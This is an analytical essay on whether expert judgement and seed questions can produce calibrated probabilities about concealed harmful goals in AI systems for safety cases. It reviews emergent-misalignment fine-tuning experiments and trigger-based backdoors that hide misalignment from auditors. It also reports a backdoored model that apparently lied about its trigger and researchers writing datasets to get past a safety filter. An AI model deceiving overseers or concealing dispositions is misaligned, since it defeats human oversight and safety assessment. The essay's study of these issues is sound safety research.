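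The analyst combines the answers by averaging the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging the ends of their ranges is easier but can give a badly misleading result. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth. Averaging the distributions gives a range from about 0 to 11, which preserves the disagreement.

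This version of the model needs questions about quantities, so "Does this AI system have a harmful goal?" would have to become something like "Of 1,000 systems trained this way, how many would sabotage a task under the following conditions?"

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weighting gives experts an incentive to report honestly on each question. The table of scores gives some reason to doubt that it does, because an expert whose wide ranges contain all ten answers could raise his calibration score from 0.55 to 0.83 by deliberately making two of the ranges miss. Cooke's scores reward honesty about long-run frequencies over a whole set of questions, which is a weaker guarantee. I doubt that many experts would do this. The greater risk to a safety case is an expert who answers the seed questions honestly and then slants his answer to the target question,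 which nobody will score.

### What ten seed questions can reveal

In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013), Cooke simulated experts to see how quickly seed questions expose overconfidence. One expert was perfectly calibrated, while another gave 90% ranges that contained the truth only 60% of the time, which Cooke calls severe overconfidence.

On five seed questions, the severely overconfident expert had a 36% chance of scoring below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. On ten questions, about the number most studies use, the chance was 54%, so he would pass almost half the time. He also had a 14% chance of outscoring the perfectly calibrated expert. Cooke's rule of thumb is that it takes 20 questions to distinguish such an expert from a good one. Even 50 questions aren't enough to distinguish a perfectly calibrated expert from one whose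 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time.

Seed questions are still useful for identifying badly calibrated experts, who are common. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies with 530 experts, and about three quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the 0.05 threshold on questions from their own fields. An expert who passes is probably better calibrated than many colleagues, but a pass on ten questions is weak evidence that the expert's 90% ranges contain the true answer 90% of the time.

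The score is even weaker evidence about small probabilities. It depends only on how often the truth falls between or beyond an expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, so it doesn't test figures such as 1%.

### Whether the weights work on new questions

The model assumes that experts who do well on seed questions will also do well on target questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when scored on the same seed questions used to set the performance weights. This is weak evidence for the assumption, because the weights were fitted to those answers. Cross-validation is a better test, in which researchers set the weights using some of the seed questions and compare the two weightings on the rest.

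Clemen was the first to try this, leaving out one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights from the rest, and using them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still do better in at least 9 studies about a fifth of the time, so Clemen saw no significant advantage.

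In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replied that this procedure is unfair to performance weights, because leaving out a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly, and those weights are then used to predict it. His later paper illustrates this with a coin that lands heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. With all the tosses included, the experts deserve equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert appear four times as credible as the second, which lowers the combined forecast for tails to 32%. The analyst then scores that forecast on the tail she left out. Repeated over ten tosses, this makes the method look about 90 times worse than it is.

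In 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions, Cooke instead split the questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He puts the probability of a result this good by chance at 0.0012, although the two comparisons from each study involve the same experts and so aren't fully independent.

In *The effect of the number of seed variables* (2014), Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every possible split in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke then applied corrected code from that project to newer studies, and Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis. In the table, "better" means a higher product of calibration and information.

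| Test | Seed questions held out | Performance weights did better |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible subset | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | 20% | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% | 42 of 49 studies |

The last two rows overlap, since the 49 studies include the 33. Lin and Cheng did not find the same pattern. They left out one question at a time, as Clemen did, and found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies and none in 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those in the original studies. Despite Lin and Cheng's result, I think there is good evidence that performance weights usually earn a higher combined score on fresh seed questions.

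The advantage of performance weights comes from information, not calibration, which is unfortunate for safety cases. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights gave about twice as much information as equal weights but had a lower calibration score on the held-out questions. When 80% of the seed questions were used to set the weights, the calibration score for performance weights was about three quarters of the score for equal weights. Across the 49 studies, the average calibration scores were 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke's own half-splits gave slightly better results for performance weights. By my count, their calibration score was higher in 13 comparisons, lower in 7 and the same in 6, a difference that could easily be chance.

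The loss of calibration that Cooke and colleagues call modest does not look modest once the size of the test sets is considered. The average scores, 0.43 and 0.54, are close for a score that can vary by factors of thousands, but a study with ten seed questions leaves only two for testing, and even a poor panel won't often get a very low score on two questions. If every test set had two questions and the panels' errors had no consistent direction, then by the formula the average scores would correspond to 90% ranges that contain the truth about 88% of the time with equal weights and 74% of the time with performance weights. This conversion is rough, since some studies had larger test sets.

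Equal weights probably do well on calibration because experts disagree, so averaging their distributions produces a wide range, which usually contains the truth. For many decisions, halving the range is worth some loss of calibration, since a range that includes nearly everything is no help. But in a safety case, if equal weights give an upper bound of 4% on the share of systems in some class that have harmful goals, and performance weights give 2%, the 2% bound helps the developer only if the true share exceeds it as rarely as the panel claims.

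Results also varied widely between panels. In a study labelled San Diego, performance weights beat equal weights on the full set of seed questions but lost on the held-out questions at every split size Colson and Cooke tried. In a study of fistula, all eight experts scored poorly. Cooke set the weights using just one or two seed questions, and they beat equal weights in only 21 of 55 trials. Across the 33 studies, the best predictor that performance weights would work was a high calibration score for the panel's best expert. If everyone on a panel is badly calibrated, the weights can only favour the experts who are less badly calibrated than the rest.

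An expert's weight can depend on a single question. In a study of how radioactive material would spread through the air, one expert's weight ranged from 0.41 to 1 depending on which of 23 seed questions Cooke left out. Cooke and colleagues describe a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. There are 560 ways to choose 13 of those questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these selections, and seven of them had weights that ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general and not any specific set of weights, but a developer defending one AI system would be relying on one specific set.

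### Whether experts really differ

Critics of performance weights suspect that the differences between experts are mostly noise, caused by tiredness, distraction or the choice of questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly redistributed each panel's answers to each seed question among its members, creating imaginary experts whose answers came from several real ones. They did this 1,000 times for each panel and compared the imaginary experts' scores with the real experts' scores.

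If the real experts differed only by noise, the panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It did in 20. Other measures, such as the spread of scores within a panel, also suggested that the experts differed by more than noise. Cooke and colleagues estimate that noise could explain the results in about a fifth of the panels.

So some experts are consistently better than others across a set of seed questions, and this is the best argument I know for measuring performance at all. But it doesn't show whether the better experts know more or just tend to give wide ranges. Giving wide ranges would also help on the target questions if they were as hard as the seed questions, but it could fail badly on harder ones, as the calculations for the training experiments showed.

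### Held-out seed questions are not targets

Colson and Cooke explain why researchers test the method on seed questions. A true test would compare the panel's answers to the target questions with the facts, but people consult experts because those facts are unavailable. Cooke mentions a few studies in which somebody later observed the targets, but even a good collection of these cases would lean towards targets that were fairly easy to observe.

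Cross-validation results provide only limited evidence about whether experts are calibrated about AI goals. When researchers split a set of seed questions, both parts come from the same analyst, the same field and the same search for questions with available answers, so the parts are alike. A successful test therefore shows that an expert's performance is fairly stable within the set, but it can't show that the set resembles the target questions, which differ from every seed question at least in that nobody could find their answers.

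How much this difference matters depends on why the target question has no known answer. Sometimes the answer just lies in the future. A panel estimating next decade's ice loss, for example, is dealing with the same physics as in its seed questions about recent years, though over a longer period. When an AI system conceals its goal, the answer is missing partly because of that concealment, which also affects the evidence the experts see. The concealment therefore keeps the question from serving as a seed question and is also a reason to expect unusual errors in the experts' answers.

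### Relevant and irrelevant seed questions

Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022), in *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, came closer to testing whether seed questions have to resemble the targets. Good seed questions are hard to find in many fields, so analysts are tempted to use easier ones from elsewhere. Hemming and colleagues used question sets that included many "irrelevant" questions, which analysts would normally consider outside the field of interest. They set experts' weights using either the relevant or the irrelevant questions, then compared those weights with equal weights on held-out questions.

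Performance weights again achieved a higher combined score than equal weights without improving calibration. Surprisingly, weights based on irrelevant questions worked about as well as weights based on relevant ones. Yet the experts could not adapt their knowledge to vastly different fields, and good results on the questions used to set the weights did not accurately predict performance on irrelevant questions outside that set.

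Relevant and irrelevant questions worked equally well for raising the combined score, but neither kind produced better calibration than counting everyone equally. The lack of difference therefore does not show that a general-knowledge quiz, about rivers and dams for example, could identify which experts to trust about AI goals.

One possible explanation is that the weights mostly favor people who give narrow ranges. An expert who gives narrow ranges about everything would get a high weight from either kind of seed question, and the panel would become more informative but no better calibrated. Another possibility is that small sets of questions produce such erratic weights that the questions' relevance hardly matters. One could test this by comparing the weights from the two kinds of question, since the same experts should get high weights from both under the first explanation but often wouldn't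 under the second. Neither explanation would give a developer reason to trust an expert's estimate of 1%.

Hemming and colleagues advise analysts who can't find relevant seed questions to weight experts equally and look for other ways to improve the judgements. This is more cautious than their comparison of the two kinds of question strictly requires, but I think it is right. Performance weights suggest that the experts have been tested for the task at hand, even when the questions used to set the weights were irrelevant to it.

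Equal weighting also works better than it sounds if the experts give full ranges. Cooke and colleagues compared averaging the experts' medians with averaging their distributions and taking the median of the result. Both methods used equal weights, but averaging the medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large. In one elicitation, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the median of the averaged distributions was quite close to 200. Adding performance weights brought a much smaller further gain, which Cooke and colleagues measured on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

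But equal weights can't show that the panel is calibrated, and they offer no protection against an error that all its members share.

Reputation is also an unreliable basis for weighting experts when a developer has no relevant seed questions, even if the experts agree about who is best. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, then compared the predictions with the results. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings were a poor guide to who did. Burgman and colleagues recommend consulting broadly defined groups, asking structured questions and giving feedback. A developer could do the first two for questions about AI goals, but feedback requires known answers, which are scarce.

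### What a seed set for a new subject needs

According to TU Delft's *2.2.1 Questions of interest and calibration questions*, the analyst should know the answers to calibration questions and the experts should not. Unpublished official data are a common source. For questions about AI goals, the analyst must know the answer from something other than the evidence the experts will judge, or the experts will get credit for sharing her mistakes. She also shouldn't tell them what share of the models in the set have a planted goal, since they could then be calibrated by giving that share as their probability for every model.

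The seed questions also have to provoke the same errors as the targets. To find such questions, Cooke and colleagues suggest that the analyst describe the target as a thought experiment, meaning a measurement that is possible in principle but not in practice, and then look for similar measurements that somebody has already made but not published. For a hidden goal, the thought experiment might record what the system does when it is sure that nobody is watching. Existing tests of AI models can supply parts of this. The hardest part to supply is a capable system that has its own reasons to hide the answer, and seed questions without one would leave out what makes the target difficult.

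A quiz about rivers is obviously irrelevant to AI goals. Irrelevance is harder to recognise when the questions are about AI models that have nothing to conceal. For example, questions about how often such models refuse harmful requests still look highly relevant.

The set of questions has to be large and varied too. Cooke estimates that an analyst needs at least about 20 questions to recognise severe overconfidence, and closely related models can't count as separate questions. Supporting a figure of 1% would take hundreds of independent cases, as calculated earlier. The set would also have to include some systems that do have harmful goals, or the analyst couldn't tell whether the expert would notice one.

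The analyst should choose the cases by a rule she fixes before she knows the answers. Otherwise the set may contain mostly the goals that were easiest to discover. She should also keep the original estimates of experts who drop out, since those who expect to do badly have the most reason to leave.

Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the method as fairly demanding even in established fields. Cooke and colleagues report that agreeing on the best seed questions often takes longer than producing them. In a new field, experts may also disagree about what counts as a correct answer, as they do about scheming.

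An analyst with enough seed questions can hold out a whole kind of question instead of a random selection, which the cross-validation studies did not do. For example, she could score experts on models whose goals researchers planted by one method and then test them on models whose goals were planted by another, or score them on models that don't conceal anything and test them on models that do. If the experts were much less calibrated on the new kind of question, she would have good reason not to assume they are calibrated about a real system. If they stayed calibrated across several such changes, each larger than the last, the target question would require less extrapolation, but she would still have no known answer to check theirs against.

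## Tests on AI models where the answer is known

Researchers can create questions with known answers by training a model in an unusual way and measuring how its behaviour changes. They can collect forecasts before the experiment and score them within days. These questions are closer to questions about the goals of AI systems than any others that can be scored.

### A result that experts did not predict

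*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks. Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples. In each example, a user asks for ordinary code, and the reply contains a security flaw without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to harmless questions unrelated to code. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who complained about a husband hire a hitman. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

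Owain Evans, the senior researcher on the project, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that his team had surveyed AI researchers and safety researchers before releasing the result, and that the respondents had not predicted anything like it. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* mentions a "pre-registered survey of experts", meaning that the organisers recorded its design in advance. Evans also mentioned a "little survey" to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. These are probably all the same survey. Both Evans and the abstract describe the outcome in words and give no probabilities.

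The experts' surprise is weak evidence about their calibration. An expert who gave the result a 5% chance may be perfectly calibrated, since one in twenty of the outcomes she gives a 5% chance should happen.

The choice of question was also unfair to the experts. Evans told AXRP that his team found the effect by accident, while testing whether models can describe their own habits, and ran the survey because they already had a surprising result. Suppose an expert gives each of 200 possible results a 5% chance and ten of them occur, which matches her forecasts. If researchers ask her only about those ten because they were surprising, she will have given a 5% chance to results that all occurred, and she will look badly miscalibrated. Dawid's theorem excludes test sets like this one, where the choice of questions depends on the outcomes.

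The survey is better evidence about what experts understood. Evans knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. To estimate whether a training process has produced harmful goals, an expert needs some idea of how training on one task changes behaviour on others, and here the field's ideas were wrong or missing.

The same project could have supplied a fairer test, because several of its experiments did not make the model broadly misaligned. These were training on secure code, training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason such as a computer security class, and putting insecure examples into the prompt instead of training on them. Training on number sequences full of figures like 666 and 911 did make the model misaligned. If experts had given a probability for each result in advance, the researchers would have had five forecasts to score instead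 of one, and anyone who expected all bad data to make a model misaligned would have done badly on the controls.

### Explanations after the fact

Some people found the result less surprising once they knew it, and two expert referees who had read the full paper disagreed about whether anyone should have expected it. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, one referee called the jump from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising". Another first wrote of an "unexpected generalisation effect", then said in the next round that the result wasn't surprising, because earlier work had found a single internal direction that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal could not explain the result, because their model still refused most harmful requests and misbehaved in response to harmless ones.

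A reader made a similar comment when Betley, Tan and colleagues announced the finding in *Emergent Misalignment*. The result had surprised this reader but seemed obvious in hindsight, since developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and the models could learn those traits as a single bundle and then reverse it. The reader also predicted, among other things, that the effect would be stronger in models trained to show those traits. Betley and colleagues later compared two versions of one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and found more misaligned answers in the version without that training. So an explanation that fit the known result led to a prediction that failed in this test. One comparison doesn't refute the explanation, and the researchers say that others should check how robust the difference is.

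In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make a more systematic case for predictability. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how far each prompt's representation in the original model was from the average representation of the fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned the model and had another AI system score how evil its answers were. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get answers with higher evil scores. The rank correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that a closer prompt always got a higher score. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

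This is good evidence that emergent misalignment follows a pattern. The −0.73 comes from the layer of each model that gave the best result, though the pattern held in many layers. But Li and colleagues found the pattern when they already had the outcomes, and no human forecaster took part. Their measure predicts which prompts will draw worse answers, not how likely a model is to become misaligned. A rank correlation also measures only discrimination, not calibration. If a forecaster halved all her probabilities, her ranking and her correlation would stay the same, but her calibration could get much worse. To turn a distance into a calibrated probability, someone has to fit it to the outcomes of earlier experiments.

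### What counts as the answer

Even in these experiments, researchers know exactly what they did to the model but are less certain what it became. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only about 6% of the time on a larger set that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The rate rose when they asked for answers as Python code, which looked more like the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the usual misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of prompts, and that some tests count a loss of ability as a change in behaviour.

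The judges are usually AI systems too. Li and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human scores on 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6. They consider the judge reliable enough for finding a trend over many prompts, which is their purpose. Its scores would be a weak basis for deciding whether one expert's forecast about one model had come true.

An answer can also change after further experiments. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first suggested that a few good examples could cure a misaligned model almost immediately. But the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths and kept the meaning, models could again become misaligned, recover and relapse. A forecaster who had given a low probability to a quick and lasting cure would have seemed wrong after the first experiment and correct after the second.

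Organisers can give forecasts clear outcomes by fixing the prompts, the judge and the threshold beforehand, but the forecasts are then about one particular measurement. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, two models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour can misbehave in different ways, and one behaviour can change a lot even when the overall rate is low. An expert might correctly predict a rate of 3% without knowing that all of it was deception.

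A harder problem is that the measurement may not be of a goal. In the *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues say that they purposely avoid claiming that their models have misaligned goals. The bad behaviour did not seem to serve any aim. For example, it made no important difference whether the researchers told a model that it would gain points or lose them. The published article calls the behaviour "non-goal-directed". The researchers chose the training data, ran the controls and could question the models as often as they liked, but they still would not say what the models were pursuing. If two experts had given a 10% and a 60% chance that the training would produce a harmful goal, the experiment would not have settled which was closer.

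### Forecasting misalignment from training data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ask about measurable failures and avoid the word "goal". Each question names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that training the model on the dataset will noticeably increase the failure. The benchmark contains over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure.

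Ten of the datasets consist of bad answers on one subject, which the researchers wrote to get past an automatic safety filter. Six contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two real collections of training data, and most have bad examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

To find the correct answers, Chen and colleagues gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per type of failure, before and after fine-tuning. In one question, a financial adviser asks whether putting all of his savings into high-risk investments is a smart move. Three of the options urge some caution and the fourth tells him his instinct is spot on. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and recorded a failure as having emerged if the model chose bad options significantly more often after fine-tuning, and if the increase was larger than the small shifts that harmless training causes.

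They report several measures, which test different things:

- **AUROC** measures discrimination. It is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to one where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- **Expected calibration error** measures calibration. The analyst groups similar forecasts, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Ben, the invented forecaster whose 95% claims came true 80% of the time and whose 5% claims came true 20% of the time, has an error of 0.15.
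- **The Brier score** reflects both qualities.

Chen and colleagues first tested 17 leading AI models on the questions, without special training for the task. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, so the worst did no better than guessing and the best was modestly useful. Models that forecast the effect of training on themselves scored 0.45. The leading models that the researchers checked for calibration had errors of 0.11 to 0.12.

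The researchers then built a forecaster in which an AI system searches the dataset and writes a report on any corrupting patterns. Another step scores how coherently these patterns push a model towards each type of failure. A logistic regression, which is a simple statistical formula, then estimates the probability of a given failure from four numbers: the score for that failure, the highest score for any failure, how often that failure emerged in earlier experiments, and how often the model chose bad options before fine-tuning. The researchers fitted the formula to the outcomes for 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets that were not used to fit it.

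The result was an AUROC of 0.80, a Brier score of 0.134 and a calibration error of 0.05. About 22% of the test cases were failures, so a forecaster who knew this and always said 22% would have scored about 0.172. That makes a useful baseline for the other forecasters:

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 22% | 0.50 | 0.172 |
| Inkling, an open model, without training for the task | 0.55 | 0.190 |
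| Inkling, trained on outcomes | 0.68 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers | 0.79 | 0.206 |
| The fitted formula, given the four numbers | 0.80 | 0.134 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did, from the same information. But its Brier score was worse than it would have been if it had always said 22%. If its discrimination was about the same as the formula's, its miscalibration was roughly 0.07, equivalent to every forecast being off by about 25 percentage points. A human expert could also reliably recognise which of two models is more worrying but give probabilities that are far too high or too low, and only a record of outcomes would reveal the error.

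The formula is the best evidence so far that calibration can carry over to new AI systems, because it was fitted to weaker models and stayed calibrated on stronger ones. When Chen and colleagues instead divided the models and datasets at random, the AUROC was again about 0.80, so testing on stronger models made little difference to it. But the formula was calibrated because the researchers had many outcomes to fit it to, and nobody has that many for concealed goals. The benefit of further outcomes levelled off after about 1,000 cases, so a much larger collection of the same kind might not have helped.

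The test set is less varied than its 426 questions suggest. Five models and 16 types of failure allow at most 80 questions per dataset, so all 426 could come from as few as six datasets. Chen and colleagues found that the dataset affected the outcome more than the model or the type of failure did. If one dataset corrupts a model in many ways at once, its 80 questions are closer to one observation than to 80.

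An average error of five percentage points is also too coarse to show whether small probabilities are accurate. If the formula gave a group of possible failures a 1% chance of emerging and 6% of them did, the gap would be only five points, but the formula would have understated the risk by a factor of six. The answers aren't accurate enough to test a claim of 1% either, because the significance test alone would find an increase in about 5% of models that had not changed, although the requirement of a minimum effect should remove many of these false positives.

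The test used types of failure familiar from the earlier outcomes and the same training method throughout, fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues leave unfamiliar failures and other training methods, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), to future work. An expert judging a new AI system may have to deal with both.

### From multiple choice to behaviour

A multiple-choice test shows whether a model picks the bad option from a list. A model that recognised the test could pick the good options and behave differently elsewhere. The researchers made the test slightly more artificial by dropping any question on which one of three leading models chose the bad option more than 20% of the time, on the assumption that such a question must be ambiguous. That assumption is probably right in most cases, but the rule would also remove questions on which a leading model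 really does misbehave.

Chen and colleagues ran one experiment relevant to whether success on the test carries over to behaviour. They used their forecaster to find and remove suspicious examples from one of the two real collections of training data, then trained four models on what was left. On the multiple-choice test, these models became less misaligned than models trained on the full collection. The researchers also tested one of the four, GPT-4.1, with Petri, an automated tool that audits models in conversation. Petri's misalignment score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the full data, but the margins of error overlapped. Any benefit appeared only in the longest audits, which ran to 30 turns.

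This tested the filtering, not the probabilities. A forecaster could predict behaviour well even if removing individual examples did little good. Scoring the original forecasts against behavioural audits would be a more direct test, and Chen and colleagues suggest using such audits to supply the correct answers in future. Until then, the calibration error of 0.05 applies only to choices in a quiz.

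No human experts answered the benchmark's questions, so the poor results of the leading AI models don't show that people would do badly. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work, including a study by Wen and colleagues on predicting the results of AI research, to show that language models can match or exceed people at judgement-based forecasts. Even if that holds here, it wouldn't show whether the people are calibrated. A developer could easily test this by showing its experts a description of a model and 100 examples from a dataset, which is what most of the AI forecasters saw, and asking for a probability. A few hundred such questions on fresh datasets would give each expert a longer record than any seed set in the elicitation studies.

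### Planted dispositions

A test with a planted goal comes closer to the target question, because the expert judges a finished model without knowing how it was trained, while its makers know which goal they planted. Evans described a simple version to AXRP, in which the models judged themselves. His team trained models to take risky actions only when the prompt contained a certain greeting. For the control models, the greeting appeared just as often but was unrelated to risk-taking. The researchers then asked each model whether it had a hidden trigger of this kind, known as a backdoor.

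On average, the models with a backdoor gave a higher probability to "yes" than the controls did. The difference was small and varied between training runs that differed only in details such as the order of the data. Evans thought the difference might well disappear in a different experimental setup.

One model reversed the pattern. It wrote insecure code only when its trigger appeared, and it was less likely than its control to report a backdoor. Its answers changed when the researchers threatened it with severe penalties for lying. Evans found the results confusing but took this change as some evidence that the model had been lying at first. An expert who had correctly learned from the other models that a "yes" makes a backdoor more likely and a "no" makes it less likely would have been misled about the one model with a tendency to deceive.

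Backdoors can also hide misalignment from behavioural tests. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code only after a trigger was misaligned only when the trigger was present. Auditors who don't know the trigger could run thousands of tests and see an aligned model. Auditors with access to the training data have a much better chance of finding the misalignment, so a record of successful audits is hard to interpret without knowing what the auditors had access to.

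To measure calibration, organisers need to test auditing teams on many different models, including some unaltered ones like Evans's controls, and get a probability from each team before anyone sees the answers. If five teams examine the same model and four identify its planted goal, the result helps show how easy that goal is to find. But all five teams have answered the same single question, and a correct verdict doesn't show whether a team was 55% or 99% sure.

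The answer key may also be incomplete, because developers who plant a goal in a model know what they meant to teach it, but the model may have learned more. Evans's team trained a model to write insecure code, and for some time nobody on the team knew that it would also praise tyrants. If the team had given the model to auditors with "writes insecure code" as the correct answer, an auditor who correctly reported a general hostility to people would have been marked wrong.

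### Feedback from real use

Forecasts about a model's conduct after release would avoid some of the artificiality of laboratory tests. Chen and colleagues mention an approach by Williams and colleagues that simulates deployment to predict a model's safety before its release. If a developer publishes such a prediction, for example that a model will deceive users in 2 of every 100,000 conversations, monitoring can later show whether it was right. However, monitoring counts only the misconduct that monitors can recognise.

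Failures in real use, such as those of OpenAI's model for long tasks, can also provide feedback on earlier judgements, provided that somebody wrote down a probability for them. If one expert had given a failure a 1% chance and another 10%, its occurrence would favour the second expert's estimate by ten to one. If the failure didn't occur, that would favour the first expert's estimate by only 99 to 90. A rating such as "low risk" can't be scored because it doesn't state a probability.

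Investigators of such a failure learn what the system did, but not necessarily why. A system that breaks a rule may be pursuing a hidden aim, taking a shortcut in its task or repeating a pattern from training, and each explanation leads to a different forecast of what it will do next. Betley and colleagues could not settle such a question even with models they had trained themselves, and investigators of an incident usually have far less control over the evidence.

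### Could these questions serve as seed questions?

These tests meet several of the requirements for seed questions. The analyst gets the answers from experiments, not from the expert's own evidence, and can produce many of them. If an expert does badly on the tests, a developer has good reason not to rely on her estimates. The value of a good result depends on three differences between these models and the system in a safety case.

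The most obvious difference is that researchers planted the flaws. One referee in the *Peer Review File* objected that no practitioner would train a product on insecure code. The researchers answered that similar effects had appeared with other data, and that models trained on real coding tasks in which they could cheat became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. But those models did not become broadly misaligned, so flaws that arise in ordinary training may look different from planted ones. When Li and colleagues rewrote training examples as code instead of advice, without changing their content, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average. An expert could learn to spot the kinds of dataset that researchers use and still fail on ordinary training data.

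Planted flaws are also more common than natural ones are likely to be, which creates the base-rate problem described earlier. Failures emerged in 22% of the forecasting benchmark's test cases. Suppose an expert is calibrated there and gives a suspicious dataset a 50% chance of causing a failure. If only 1% of ordinary datasets caused a failure, the same evidence would justify a probability of about 3.5%.

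The system in a safety case is also likely to be stronger than the models in the seed questions. Betley and colleagues report that emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models, appeared in about 20% of GPT-4o's answers and rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1. An expert who had learned from the weaker models alone would have expected almost none in GPT-4o. The forecasting formula did better at predicting stronger models from weaker ones, so this can sometimes be done. But GPT-4.1 was among the strongest models in the formula's test, and it is well behind the systems for which developers now write safety cases. Researchers can test forecasters on each new generation of models, but there will always be a newer generation on which they haven't been tested.

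The remaining difference, between dispositions that a model shows openly and those it conceals, matters most. Most of the misaligned answers in these experiments were blatant. Evans compared the models to cartoon villains who announce their plans, and he worried about training that would teach a model to be malicious only when it can get away with it. A few answers came closer to concealment. When asked to choose historical figures for a dinner party, one model named Marie Curie, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. It didn't mention poisoning them until the end of the answer, so a judge who read only the names would have marked the answer as aligned.

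Researchers can study part of this difference by building models whose dispositions show only when a secret trigger is present, and using those models as the held-out kind of question described earlier. An expert who stayed calibrated on them would deserve more trust, but she would have shown only that she can allow for a kind of concealment that people designed.

A more revealing experiment, which Evans named as an open problem, would test whether narrow training can produce a model that tries hard to hide its misalignment. If it can, researchers would have examples of concealment they had not written into the training data. But they could use only the examples they detected, and they would wrongly label the models that hid their misalignment best as aligned.

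## How present safety documents use expert judgement

Published safety documents already rely on judgements about the goals of AI systems, some from people and some from language models. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues had a language model play a panel of experts and estimate probabilities for doubts about a safety case. Lorenz and Fritz tested a similar procedure in more detail in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of human experts. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 assesses its model Claude Opus 4.6. It is a better example of a developer's practice than OpenAI's safety cases for training runs, which OpenAI still describes as something to aim for. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives an outside opinion of Anthropic's assessment.

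| Source | Who judges | What they judge | Form of answer | What anyone scored them on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini | Doubts about a safety case, including scheming | Probability | 100 general forecasting questions |
| Lorenz and Fritz | Five roles played by GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 | How well AI agents hack, and how much AI helps malware authors | Probability | Three cybersecurity benchmarks |
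| MIT | 272 human experts | Chance of catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks | Probability | Nothing reported |
| Anthropic | The company's staff | Claude Opus 4.6's goals and the risk of sabotage | Words | Nothing reported |
| METR | Outside reviewers | Anthropic's claims | Words | Nothing reported |

The only judges with a measured record are language models, and the record includes no questions about AI systems' goals.

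### Language models as a panel of experts

Both language-model panels imitate the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts estimate a quantity separately and give their reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. This usually takes months with people and minutes with language models.

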